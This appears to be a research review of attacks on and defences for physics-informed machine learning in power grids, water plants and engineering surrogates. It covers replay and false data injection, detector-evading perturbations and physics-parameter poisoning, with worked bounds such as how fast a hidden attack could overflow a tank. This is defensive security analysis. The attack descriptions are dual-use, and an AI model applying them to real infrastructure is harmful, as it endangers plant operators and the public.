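An attacker can replay old readings without using any equations, because readings recorded from the plant already satisfy them, apart from noise. A recording of every meter from an earlier time equals Hx_old plus ordinary noise. Replaying it in effect adds H(x_old − x_now) to the present true readings, which is a false data injection with c = x_old − x_now.

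But the attacker has to replace every reading that would contradict the recording. Suppose the triangle's state changes from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1). Replaying the recorded readings for meters 1 and 3 hides the change completely, because meter 2 reads the same in both states. Replaying only meter 1's leaves a residual of 0.115.

A recording also doesn't respond to new commands. If the controller opens a valve and the recorded flow doesn't change, a check that includes commands can reveal the replay. In steady operation the commands barely change, so little contradicts the recording. This may partly explain why the detectors in Blakely's tests missed almost all replayed readings.

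Many anomaly detectors proposed for industrial plants learn what is normal from past data instead of using stated equations. They face the same problem, because a detector can flag only departures from the patterns it checks. In *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba (2023) studied concealment attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the process and alters the readings to hide it. Erba restricted which readings the attacker can change in some attacks, using replay as the baseline. Other attacks were generic, and each should break particular kinds of consistency in the data, so a detector that misses one is probably not checking that kind. Erba also looked for the smallest changes that evade a detector whose workings the attacker knows. The detectors tested range from simple statistical forecasts of a single sensor to neural networks that reconstruct many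 readings at once.

### How fast can a hidden attack do damage?

Every alarm tolerates some noise, and an attacker can use that tolerance. If τ is 0.05 in the triangle and noise is negligible, an attacker with access only to meter 1 can change its reading by up to 0.087 without triggering the alarm, which moves the estimate of x₁ by 0.058. Liu and colleagues calculated the largest undetected error in the estimate that attackers could cause if they controlled at most a tenth of the meters. It was more than ten times as large on the 300-bus grid as on the 9-bus grid.

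That is the error in a single snapshot, but errors can accumulate in a running process, so the useful measure is how much damage a hidden attacker can do per hour. In an example with invented figures, a controller keeps a water tank's level reading at its setpoint. A detector uses the flow meters to predict how much the level should change each minute, and tolerates a mismatch of 2 mm. The attacker lowers the reading relative to the true level by another 2 mm every minute. The controller compensates, so the reading stays constant while the real level rises by 2 mm a minute. If the rim is 500 mm above the setpoint, the tank overflows after 250 minutes.

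Halving the tolerance would double that time but cause more false alarms. A detector that keeps a running total of the mismatches does better. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 mm from the total every minute, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm at 10 mm. Noise still mostly cancels out, but the attacker can hide only about 10 mm at the start and 0.5 mm a minute after that. Overflow then takes about 980 minutes, more than 16 hours, which gives an operator on a routine inspection a chance to see the water.

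This kind of bound is valuable because it holds for every attack on the level sensor that avoids the alarm. But it depends on the flow meter readings being correct. An attacker who also falsifies those can make the mismatch zero at any rate of filling, and then only pump capacity limits the damage.

### What can separate two possible states

A physical equation rules out impossible states but gives no reason to prefer one possible state to another. Training the network better or penalising the physics residual more strictly does not change this, so choosing between possible states requires information from outside the equations.

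It can be a set of readings that the attacker cannot alter. If the protected meters alone determine the state, any attack that leaves them unchanged must have c = 0. In the triangle, protecting any two meters is enough. A large grid needs at least as many protected meters as it has state variables, which means 300 of the 1,122 meters on the 300-bus grid, although protecting fewer still makes attacks harder. Encrypting and authenticating the channel between meter and control centre protects a reading only if the meter itself has not been compromised. Extra sensors likewise help only if the devices that handle their readings have not been compromised, since two level sensors wired to one compromised controller may give no more protection than one.

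An estimator can also use knowledge of likely operating points to tell true states from false ones. Fawzi and colleagues mention that an estimator could consider only physically possible states, such as non-negative ones, and the idea extends to ruling out states that are possible but improbable. If x₁ has never exceeded 0.35 at this time of day, an estimate of 0.4 is suspicious even if the residual is zero. The attacker can respond by choosing a common false state. Relying heavily on past experience is also a safety risk, because real emergencies are improbable too and the estimator may dismiss a true warning.

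A neural network trained on normal operation acquires this kind of knowledge whether or not its loss includes a physics term. If a PINN resists a false data injection that satisfies the power-flow equations, that resistance probably comes mostly from its training data. A fair test therefore has to compare the PINN with an otherwise identical network trained without the physics term.

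## Do physics-informed estimators and detectors withstand false readings?

Falas and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison for state estimation on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses. The PINN and the ordinary network both estimate voltages from the power injections at every bus, and both learned from simulated daily load profiles with added measurement noise. The PINN's loss also includes the penalty on currents described earlier and can include a third term for values that stay constant in steady operation, such as the voltage at a generator bus.

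The attacker controls the readings from one bus and shifts them by 10%, then 20%, then 30% of their true value over 100 consecutive snapshots. This requires no knowledge of the grid or the neural network. The table shows the most by which the PINN's average error was below the ordinary network's.

| Grid | Honest readings | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 57% lower | 93% lower |
| 118 buses | 83% lower | 76% lower |

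On the 118-bus grid, the PINN was already far more accurate with unaltered readings, so its lead under attack may only reflect that existing advantage. On the 14-bus grid, its lead grew under attack, which is better evidence that the physics term helps against false readings. This is plausibly because currents depend on the voltage differences between neighbouring buses, so a penalty on currents penalises estimates in which one bus's voltage is inconsistent with its neighbours'. False readings at a single bus tend to produce such estimates.

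The search for good settings favoured the PINN. Falas and colleagues tried all 66 combinations of the three loss weights in steps of 0.1, with ten trials each. Only one combination is the ordinary network, so the best PINN was chosen from many more candidates. On the 14-bus grid, though, most mixtures of data and physics beat the ordinary network, so the larger choice of PINNs can't explain the whole difference.

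More seriously, Falas and colleagues did not run a classical estimator under the same attack. Power injections alone give 236 readings for the 235 unknowns of the 118-bus grid (118 voltage magnitudes and 117 angles, since one bus is the reference). The one spare equation is roughly the total balance of power, which can show that some reading is false but not which one. Control centres usually meter line flows as well. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) runs classical estimators on the same two grids with about three readings for every unknown. With that much redundancy, a 30% error at one large bus would probably stand out.

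### Learning the balance between data and physics

In 2026, Falas and colleagues addressed a harder attack on the 118-bus grid and a weakness in their earlier design, whose loss weights stayed fixed throughout training. The new network trains only on snapshots without attacks. Its loss combines the physics residuals for active and reactive power (L_p and L_q) with the errors in voltage magnitude and angle (L_v and L_θ). The network learns the weights of these four terms during training through homoscedastic uncertainty weighting, a method from computer vision.

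1. Each part m gets a trainable number s_m, and the loss becomes the sum of ½·e^(−2s_m)·L_m + s_m over the four parts. The weight of a part is w_m = e^(−2s_m). The extra s_m stops training from shrinking every weight to zero.
2. The program adds up the two physics weights and the two data weights and takes their ratio, r = (w_p + w_q)/(w_v + w_θ).
3. If r falls below 1, the program adds a penalty of λ_r·(ln r)², where λ_r is a constant. If the physics weights are at least as large as the data weights, there is no penalty.

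For a given L_m, the expression in the first step is smallest when w_m = 1/L_m. If the voltage loss is 0.04 and the active-power loss is 0.5, their weights tend towards 25 and 2, and each part then contributes 0.5 to the total. Cutting either loss by a tenth then reduces the total by the same amount. This also solves the cooling tank's units problem, because multiplying a loss by 3,600 divides its weight by 3,600. A physics loss that stays large could lose its weight, but the penalty in the third step guards against that.

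The safeguard is soft. In the reported run, the physics terms dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the data. After that, the data terms dominated and r settled near 0.38.

Falas and colleagues compared this network with two others. One has constant weights set in advance by an automatic search. The other, the "frozen" network, trains from the start with the adaptive network's final weights. If only the final weights mattered, the frozen network would do as well as the adaptive one.

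### Attacks that satisfy the grid's equations

The attacker in the 2026 study works inside one of three zones, which contain 16, 12 and 10 buses, and keeps the readings roughly consistent with the power-flow equations. The attacker knows the grid's layout and electrical constants and looks for the false state that differs most from the true one within those limits. The zone's total power must also stay almost unchanged, so the one spare equation does not reveal the attack either.

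The attack has two versions. In the simpler one, each injection may change by up to 75% of its true value, and the mismatch with the power-flow equations only has to stay within the normal range. In the stealthier one, the mismatch at each bus must also stay within about 5% of its value before the attack, so that even an operator who knows the usual pattern of mismatches would notice nothing.

The table gives the average error against the true state, in thousandths. Voltages are in multiples of the standard voltage and angles in radians, and both count equally in the average.

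| Attack | Zone | Adaptive weights | Fixed weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Simple | 2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Simple | 3 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Stealthier | 1 | 10.5 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| Stealthier | 2 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 11.3 |
| Stealthier | 3 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 51.8 |

Averaged over the six tests, adaptive weighting cut the error by 55% compared with fixed weights and by 72% compared with frozen ones. The frozen network did worse than the fixed one in four of them, so training in order, physics first and data later, seems to matter more than the final weights. However, Falas and colleagues describe the frozen network's training as erratic and report no repeated runs, so part of the 72% may be chance.

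When the attack became stealthier, the average error rose by 71% with adaptive weights, 177% with fixed weights and 125% with frozen weights. This is surprising, because the extra constraints on a stealthier attack should limit what the attacker can do. One possible explanation is that the 75% limit on injections is stated only for the simple attack, so the stealthier one may change them by more. Another is that the attacker maximises the distortion of the grid's state, and the network's error need not rise with that distortion. With adaptive weights, the error almost quadrupled in zone 1 but fell slightly in zone 2.

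### What the 118-bus comparison leaves out

Every network in that comparison is a PINN, including the one further baseline, an older fixed-weight design that Falas and colleagues retrained on this grid, whose errors were 3.5 and 6.7 times as large under the two attacks. The study shows that one way of weighting the physics works better than others, but not that the physics itself protects the estimator, because it tested no network without physics. It also gives no errors for unaltered readings. As on the 118-bus grid in 2025, the network that does better under attack may simply be more accurate whether or not it is attacked.

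The test gives the estimator injections that fit a false state, then scores it on how close it comes to the true one. A program that solved the power-flow equations perfectly would therefore score badly. An estimator that ignored its inputs and always returned the average state would be immune to the attack, and it might score well, since the training snapshots have low variance according to Falas and colleagues. So a low error on this test may come from the training data or just from a weak reaction to the inputs.

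The published error is an average over all 118 buses, but the attack changes at most 16 of them. If all the error lay inside the largest attacked zone, the average error there would be about seven times that figure.

A simple statistical test used by Hoque and colleagues, in which all the physics comes from the classical estimator, offers a useful comparison. They used attacks that leave the measurement residual unchanged, and examined the estimated states instead. Loads rise and fall in regular patterns, so normal states occupy only a few combinations of voltages and angles, and the test measures how far a new state lies from those combinations. On the 118-bus grid, with a false-alarm target of 5%, it caught every attack that shifted an angle by 0.05 degrees or more per time step. At 0.02 degrees it caught 48%, against 14% for a test that looks for unexpected changes over time. They note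 that an attacker can evade tests of this kind by choosing a false state that fits the usual patterns.

### Attacks aimed at the network

The attacker in the 2026 study targets a model of the grid and never uses the neural network. An attacker with a copy of the network could search directly for the readings that most distort its estimate. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) sets out such a search for a neural detector. The attacker starts with a false data injection that passes the residual test and looks for the smallest further change that makes the detector label the readings as normal. The change may alter only readings from sensors the attacker already controls, and the result must still pass the residual test. An attack on an estimator would instead maximise the error in the voltages.

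Neither Falas study included such a search, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who has the network. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on the heat and Poisson equations, networks trained on the physics loss alone failed badly once the perturbation was designed against them, which is a reason for caution.

### A digital twin for water plants

Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026) attacked their own defence in *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins*. Their system, i-SDT (intelligent Self-Defending Digital Twin), uses recorded data from two water testbeds. SWaT is a small working treatment plant with 51 sensors and 36 staged attacks, and WADI is a distribution network with 127 sensors and 15 attacks.

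One network predicts the next readings from the last ten. Its loss penalises predictions that violate conservation of mass in a tank or the Hazen-Williams formula, which links the flow through a pipe to the drop in pressure. A second network classifies the differences between readings and predictions over the last 50 seconds as normal operation, an attack on one stage of the plant, or an attack on several stages.

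The table shows the results on SWaT. The F1 score combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) into one number between 0 and 1.

| Detector | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| TranAD, the best of four ordinary detectors | 0.819 | 5.9% |
| i-SDT without the physics loss | 0.853 | 6.7% |
| i-SDT | 0.894 | 3.3% |

The comparison with TranAD is uneven, as Homaei and colleagues acknowledge. The four ordinary detectors learned only to model normal data and relied on a simple classifier to sort attacks into classes, whereas Homaei and colleagues trained i-SDT's second network to do that sorting. The middle row gives a fairer comparison because it shows the same system without the physics loss. Removing that loss lowers F1 by 0.041, a little over half of i-SDT's lead over TranAD, and doubles the false alarms. This is good evidence that the physics loss improves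 detection of these recorded attacks.

Even so, a rate of 3.3% adds up to about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. Homaei and colleagues say industrial operation needs a rate below 1%. A stricter alarm threshold lowered the rate to 1.1%, with an F1 of 0.874.

In the adversarial test, the attacker had full knowledge of i-SDT and used its gradients to find the changes to the readings that would best hide an attack. With changes of up to 0.1 (probably in standard deviations, since the system scales each sensor that way), F1 fell to 0.847 and 3 of the 36 attacks escaped detection. With changes of up to 0.3, F1 fell to 0.753 and 8 escaped. Homaei and colleagues credit the physics loss with this resistance. But they did not attack the version without it or any of the ordinary detectors, so the test can't show where the resistance comes from.

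They also exclude an attacker who satisfies all the conservation equations at once. They argue that this would require simultaneous access to every PLC across separate parts of the plant's network. That may be true of the whole plant, but the mass balance of one tank involves only its level and the flows in and out, so a local forgery may need few sensors, like the four-meter attacks on power grids. The system's scope also excludes false commands to actuators and attacks on water chemistry.

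When i-SDT detects an attack, it hands control to a program that plans actions with wider safety margins. In a separate hydraulic simulator, this program avoided critical safety violations in all 51 attacks. Homaei and colleagues warn against treating this result as a certified guarantee. With only 51 trials, the true failure rate could still be several per cent.

### Checking the equations while the plant runs

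i-SDT uses physics mainly during training. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) instead computes physical checks on every new set of readings. A language model wrote these checks for BATADAL, a simulated city water network with seven tanks. One check compares the flow through a pump with the pump's on/off status and the rise in pressure across it. A program then fits their unknown constants to a year of normal data, and the detector runs without the language model.

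On the seven test attacks, the best version reached an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the strongest of six statistical and neural detectors without physics. Precision was about the same, but recall rose from 0.349 to 0.874. Four of the attacks hid their effects behind false readings. None of the detectors without physics kept its alarm on for more than 36% of any of these four attacks, while the physical checks kept theirs on for 82% to 99% of each.

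Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each quantity normally varies. As an invented example, suppose a tank's level moves by a metre over a day but can be predicted from the flows to within 2 cm. A false shift of 20 cm is unremarkable for the level but ten times the normal prediction error. An ordinary detector tends to learn the large daily swings, which hide a shift of that size.

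One test attack altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed in its normal range. No detector kept its alarm on for more than about a quarter of that attack. The seven attacks come from an old competition, so nobody designed them to evade these checks.

Physical checks can only cover what the sensors measure. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) found that five relations extracted from normal SWaT data detected 12 of 35 attacks, and nine detected 20. They cite an earlier audit in which such relations flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The missed attacks struck parts of the plant without suitable meters or stayed within normal noise.

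### Chemical processes, microgrids and vehicle charging

There is much less evidence outside grids and water plants. *Cyber-Attack Detection and Resilient Control Using Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Wu, Wang and Wu, 2024) describes a detector for a simulated chemical process and reports that it outperformed purely data-driven methods, but the conference abstract gives no figures. The detector is "physics-informed" in an unusual sense, because its loss contains knowledge of how attacks typically look and of the sensor noise. It was tested on two standard attack patterns. Min-max attacks push a reading to the edge of its allowed range, while surge attacks do so briefly and then settle at a smaller error. If the loss described those same patterns, success against them would be little evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

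*PTMTD* (2026) describes how Suprabhath and colleagues combined a PINN with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing state, to detect and correct false data in small direct-current grids. They tested the combination in simulation and on real-time hardware.

Perry, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Learning-based Attack Analytics for Electric Vehicle Charging Management Systems*, trained a PINN to imitate five charging stations on a 33-bus grid. They then used it to find false voltage and current readings that disturb charging as much as possible without exceeding the anomaly detector's limits. They assume the attacker knows those limits and the control algorithms. The study shows that an attacker can use a differentiable model of the physics to design false readings, but it is not evidence for PINNs as a defence.

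*Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) notes that nobody had yet studied PINN-based attack detection comprehensively across different attacks and grid layouts.

### Attackers who adapt

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built an attack that works without access to the grid model or the detectors. It learns approximate physical relationships from past readings of the compromised sensors. On a 300-bus grid, its false readings evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time on average. Islam and colleagues also note that recent physics-informed detectors have not been shown to withstand an attacker who adapts.

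Nijsse and colleagues tested attackers who know the physical checks, although the target was the training data. Ten water plants jointly train one detector, and three secretly supply recordings of attacks labelled as normal so that the detector learns to ignore those attacks. A gate rejects any batch of data that breaks the physical relations, so the attackers adjust their data until it satisfies those relations. The gate still prevented 78% of the loss in recall (95% confidence interval 57 to 97%), so satisfying the relations removed most of the attack's effect, but probably not all of it.

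The results support a fairly modest claim of robustness. Adding physics to training reduced estimation errors on simulated grids when one bus sent crude false readings, and it improved detection of recorded attacks on a small water plant. Explicit checks at run time did well against attacks that concealed only some of their effects. The decisive experiment for a PINN facing an attacker who knows both the network and the equations is still missing. It would repeat the comparison with and without the physics loss, but let the attacker optimise against each version using only readings that satisfy the plant's equations.

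## Why can an accurate learned plant model still be badly wrong?

Engineers usually judge a surrogate model by its average error on test cases that resemble the training data. A model with a low error on those cases may still react far too strongly to unusual changes in its inputs, or it may have learned the wrong physics because someone entered a wrong constant in the equation.

### Four models of a nuclear heat exchanger

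In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues attacked four surrogates for a heat exchanger of a type considered for advanced reactors. All four are neural operators, networks that turn a whole input profile into a whole field of outputs. The 102 inputs are the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat flux (heat entering per unit area) at 100 points along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. A conventional simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, while a trained network takes about 2 milliseconds. After training on 1,236 simulations, the networks had errors of 1.3 to 1.5% on 310 others.

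The attacker can query the network but can't see inside it. For each of the 310 cases, the attacker replaces up to ten inputs with values within one standard deviation of the training average. It searches for damaging changes using differential evolution, which repeatedly recombines a population of candidates and keeps the more damaging ones. The table shows how often the attack moved the output by more than 30%, and the largest change it found.

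| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 48% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37% |

Roy and colleagues summarise this as errors of 37 to 63% from changing fewer than 1% of the inputs. With 102 inputs, fewer than 1% means only one, and no single-input attack moved the output by more than 40%. The 63% error for S-DeepONet required changing at least three inputs, and the 48% error for NOMAD at least five.

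A control test applied 50 random changes of the same kind to each case. With three altered inputs, random changes succeeded against S-DeepONet in 1.0% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the search. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the search evaluated thousands of candidates per case, but it does show that testing with random noise would rarely reveal the weakness.

They also ran a very simple z-score check, which raises an alarm when an output lies more than three standard deviations from its usual value. Every successful single-input attack passed the check. When three or more inputs were altered, at most 28% passed, and none did for S-DeepONet. The attacks it caught included those that did the most damage.

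### How much of the change is an error?

These percentages compare the network's output under attack with its own output before the attack, so they don't show how far it was from the correct answer for the altered inputs. Unlike the correct label for a slightly altered image, the solution to a physical equation generally changes when its input does, so *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) uses a numerical solver to compute the correct answer for each altered input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* (2022) compared another type of neural operator with a solver and found that the gap widened rapidly as the input changes grew.

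For three of the four heat-exchanger networks, every successful single-input attack altered the inlet speed or temperature. The attacker could, for example, raise the reported speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second. A real increase of that size, about 19%, would also change the exchanger's output, so part of the change in the network's output is the correct response to a false reading. A perfect simulation given the same reading would have shown the operator much the same false output.

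The evidence against S-DeepONet is much stronger. About half of the successful three-input attacks on it altered only heat-flux values, and these moved the output by 43% on average. POD-DeepONet's predictions barely depend on the 100 heat-flux values, yet they match the simulations to within 1.5%. Heat flux must therefore have little influence on pressure and flow in these simulations, and S-DeepONet's strong sensitivity to three of the values is almost certainly spurious. The likely cause is that S-DeepONet processes the profile in order from one end to the other, so the last few values, where the attacks clustered, have the most influence on its internal memory.

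The altered values lie within one standard deviation, but they can be unusual for their position on the wall. Every training profile is half a sine wave, which falls to about zero at both ends of the wall. The attacker's replacement values lie between 6.3 and 18.9 kilowatts per square metre, so replacing a value at either end creates a spike that no training example contains. A check that compares neighbouring points would probably catch it.

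### How many inputs matter?

Roy and colleagues explain the differences between the networks partly by their effective perturbation dimension, which is roughly the number of inputs that matter. Let s_i be the strength of the whole output's reaction to a small change in input i. Then

d_eff = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

Four inputs with sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 6²/12 = 3. For the 102 inputs here, the result can range from 1, if only one input has any effect, to 102, if all have the same effect. The measured values are 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for the other two. When the value is low, altering a few sensors can have most of the effect of altering all of them, which helps an attacker who can reach only those few.

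Vulnerability also depends on how strongly a network reacts to changes in its inputs. Roy and colleagues argue that POD-DeepONet is less vulnerable than its value of 1.0 suggests because its average sensitivity is low, at 0.0003 compared with 0.0023 for MIMONet. But that average includes about 100 inputs with almost no effect. Almost all of the total sensitivity, 102 × 0.0003 or about 0.03, comes from one input, which is therefore about 13 times as influential as MIMONet's average input. This fits the table, in which POD-DeepONet is the easiest network to attack through a single input but hardly any easier to attack through ten inputs than through one. Roy and colleagues also argue that the damage is limited because the network's output is always a blend of 32 fixed patterns.

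One of their suggested defences is to run several different networks side by side. Single-input attacks built against S-DeepONet worked on the other three networks only 2 to 6% of the time, although attacks built against NOMAD worked on S-DeepONet 36% of the time. Disagreement between the networks could therefore signal an attack, unless the attacker optimises against all of them together.

### Does physics-informed training prevent this?

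Roy and colleagues trained all four networks on simulation data using mean squared error and no physics loss, so none of them is a PINN. Their study is evidence about purely data-driven surrogates and doesn't show whether a physics loss would have helped.

They also prove that a network that matches a plant's responses closely enough must be about as sensitive as the plant, and they conclude that accuracy makes vulnerability unavoidable. But the theorem covers only sensitivity that the plant really has, so it explains why an accurate model of the exchanger has to react to a false inlet speed, but not why S-DeepONet reacts to three heat-flux values that barely matter.

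Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about PINNs. In their experiment, networks trained on the physics loss alone failed badly under altered inputs. Their measurements also separate genuine from spurious sensitivity. The next table gives the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, for alterations of up to 0.05 at each point. Burgers' equation is a simple model of a fluid in which steep fronts can form.

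| Equation | True solution | Physics loss only | Trained on attacks | StablePDENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.113 | 9.64 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Poisson | 0.0084 | 9.72 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Burgers | 0.33 | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

On the heat equation, the network trained only on the physics loss reacts about 86 times as strongly as the true solution. On the Poisson equation, the factor is more than 1,000.

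StablePDENet, the remedy described earlier, combines a search for damaging inputs with a penalty on changes in the residual. The search starts after 5,000 ordinary training steps and repeats every 1,000 steps. The penalty is the mean squared change in the residual divided by the mean squared change in the input. If the residual stays the same when the input changes, the output has moved roughly as the equation requires.

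The network "trained on attacks" in the table uses the search without the penalty. Training with the search alone removes most of the excess sensitivity, and adding the penalty cuts the remaining error under attack by another third to a half. On Burgers' equation, for example, the error under attack was 43% with the physics loss alone, 15% with training on attacks and 9.6% with StablePDENet. The error on unaltered inputs was 7.2%, slightly worse than the original network's 6.4%.

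In one test, on the Helmholtz equation for steady vibrations, the attacker could only add combinations of ten smooth waves. The error of the network trained on the physics loss alone rose slightly, from 32.6% to 34.7%. This is weak evidence because the network was already inaccurate, but it fits the earlier explanation that jagged changes cause the large failures. An attacker who controls individual sensors can easily produce jagged changes.

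Huang and colleagues also prove that, for linear equations, a bound on how fast the residual changes gives a bound on how fast the error changes. The bound on the error becomes very loose near resonance, where a small residual can correspond to a large error. They measured the residual only at sampled points and for sampled attacks, so they do not claim a stability certificate for the trained network.

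### Learning from the solver's answers

Another approach uses a solver to label the altered inputs. *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, by three members of the heat-exchanger team, applies it to a surrogate for Burgers' equation with 64 input points. The attacker adds a smooth bump that covers about 20 of these points. This perturbation is large, since the bump can be as high as 30 to 60% of the input's typical peak.

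The defence has two parts, active learning and denoising. In active learning, the program starts with 50 simulations, finds bumps that fool the current network, runs the solver to get the correct solutions with those bumps present, and adds these to the training data. It repeats this in rounds of 20 new simulations. At least 30% of the inputs in each round are ordinary smooth ones, and the share rises if accuracy on them starts to fall. Denoising passes the input through a narrow layer that compresses 64 numbers into 32 and expands them again, which should remove patterns that are rare in the training data. Each method in the table could use up to 600 simulations.

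| Training | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Smooth inputs and random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning only | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

These errors are measured against the solver's answer for the altered input, so they avoid the problem with the heat-exchanger figures. Training with random bumps alone removed most of the damage, which suggests that much of the original weakness came from the lack of bumps in the training data.

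The last row is suspicious, however. The attacker can add a bump of height zero, so the worst error under attack can't be lower than the error on the same clean inputs. Either the two figures come from different test inputs, or the search missed the worst bumps. Each result also comes from a single run. Training and testing used the same kind of attack, so a network that has learned to handle smooth bumps may still fail on the isolated spikes that fooled S-DeepONet.

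Simulation time is another obstacle for realistic plant models. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, 600 heat-exchanger runs would take about 19 to 38 days on one machine. StablePDENet avoids this delay, but only where the designer can write the governing equations into the loss.

### Testing against rules of thumb

Engineers sometimes have neither a fast solver nor equations simple enough to put in the loss, but still know which way a quantity should move. *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) turns such knowledge into tests for two neural networks trained on Bombardier flight data. One predicts an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, using data from 1,338 steady flight conditions. The other predicts the skin temperature of a heated wing, using data from only 90.

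A typical rule is that if an aircraft becomes heavier and slower, with its flaps and slats extended no further than before, its angle of attack must rise. The program starts from a real flight condition and searches for a nearby one within the aircraft's operating limits where the network's prediction moves the wrong way by more than a set tolerance. Other rules require the output to stay nearly constant when the inputs hardly change. The search requires only the expected direction of change, not the correct output values.

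A particle-swarm search, which moves candidates towards the best ones found so far, exposed far more violations than a genetic algorithm or random sampling. Ben Braiek and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty for each violation, which made them more consistent with the rules.

If a network's output moves in the right direction but ten times too far, a rule about direction can't catch the error, but a rule that the output should barely change can. For example, a rule that a small change in heat flux at the last few points should leave the flow nearly unchanged would probably have exposed the fault in S-DeepONet, even without a simulation.

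### A wrong constant in the equation

All these tests depend on the engineer's physics being right. Suppose an engineer models the cooling tank from earlier with k at 0.0347 per minute, half its true value of 0.0693. A PINN trained on that equation and the starting temperature of 80 °C can learn a smooth cooling curve with zero residual. The curve gives 62.4 °C after ten minutes, when the real tank is at 50 °C. The training loss can't reveal the error because it uses the same wrong k.

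McShannon and Dietrich call this physics parameter poisoning in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They changed one parameter by 5 to 200% before training and compared the resulting PINN with one trained on the intended value. The clearest results come from an equation for a substance that drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. Raising the diffusivity, which sets how fast the substance spreads, by 5% changed the solution by 1.9%. Doubling it changed the solution by 26%, and tripling it by 40.5%. The training loss rose to about four times that of the correct network but was still only 0.000025, which would look excellent to anyone without the correct network for comparison.

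The largest errors came from a model of fluid in a square box with a sliding lid. Its parameter is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Training with a Reynolds number of 800 instead of 400 changed the solution by 71%, yet the loss was 0.0071, lower than the correct network's 0.0088. A search around an intended value of 100 found a worse case, in which training with 40 changed the solution by 128% with a loss of only 0.004.

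Some of that difference is probably due to chance in training. In one series of single runs, lowering the Reynolds number from 100 to 90 changed the solution by 63%, but lowering it to 50 changed it by only 13%. A real flow would be unlikely to change more after the smaller reduction. A published benchmark for the box gives a firmer estimate. A network trained with a Reynolds number of 150 instead of 100 had about twice the correct PINN's error in horizontal velocity and 1.7 times its error in vertical velocity. The correct PINN had errors of 4.8% and 19.7%, respectively. The wrong Reynolds number therefore does increase the error, but the 71% and 128% do not measure the distance from the true flow.

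These PINNs also trained without any measurements from inside the fluid. Real readings in the loss would usually conflict with a wrong constant. For instance, a reading of 50 °C at minute ten doesn't fit the slower cooling curve. But training data often come from a simulation, and if the simulation uses the same wrong constant, the data and the equation will agree. This could happen to a grid estimator if its training snapshots and physics loss both use an outdated table of line constants.

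McShannon and Dietrich stress that none of this requires an attacker, because a misconfigured pipeline or a changed default in a shared software library has the same effect. Deliberate poisoning requires access to the settings before training, but the attacker needs no access afterwards and does not have to falsify any reading the network later receives.

### Which checks find the wrong value?

McShannon and Dietrich tried six defences, and none worked reliably:

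- Computing the residual with the documented parameter gave 3.3 times the normal value at a Reynolds number of 100. This is a useful signal, but the defender has to know what is normal, and the signal weakens at higher Reynolds numbers.
- Comparing the training loss with a correct network's worked at 100 but failed at 400, where the altered network had the lower loss.
- Training three networks with the same wrong value and comparing them failed because they differed from one another more than from the correct network.
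- Comparing the suspect network with others trained at values close to the documented one failed for the same reason.
- Re-estimating the parameter by gradient descent gave an answer that depended on the starting guess.
- Checking conservation of mass gave inconsistent results. The Reynolds number does not appear in that equation, so a flow with the wrong value can still conserve mass.

A seventh method worked. It leaves the finished network unchanged and computes its residual for a range of parameter values. The tank network's curve satisfies dT̂/dt = −0.0347(T̂ − 20), so its residual for a trial value k is

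r = (k − 0.0347)(T̂ − 20)

This is zero at k = 0.0347, the value used in training. At the documented value of 0.0693, it starts at about 2.1 °C per minute.

For the box of fluid, McShannon and Dietrich tried 31 values on three networks of each kind. The residual was smallest at 100 to 105 for networks trained with 100, and at 145 to 155 for networks trained with 150. The method also recovered a doubled viscosity and a tripled diffusivity exactly. It needs no retraining or outside data, but the defender has to know which parameter to suspect.

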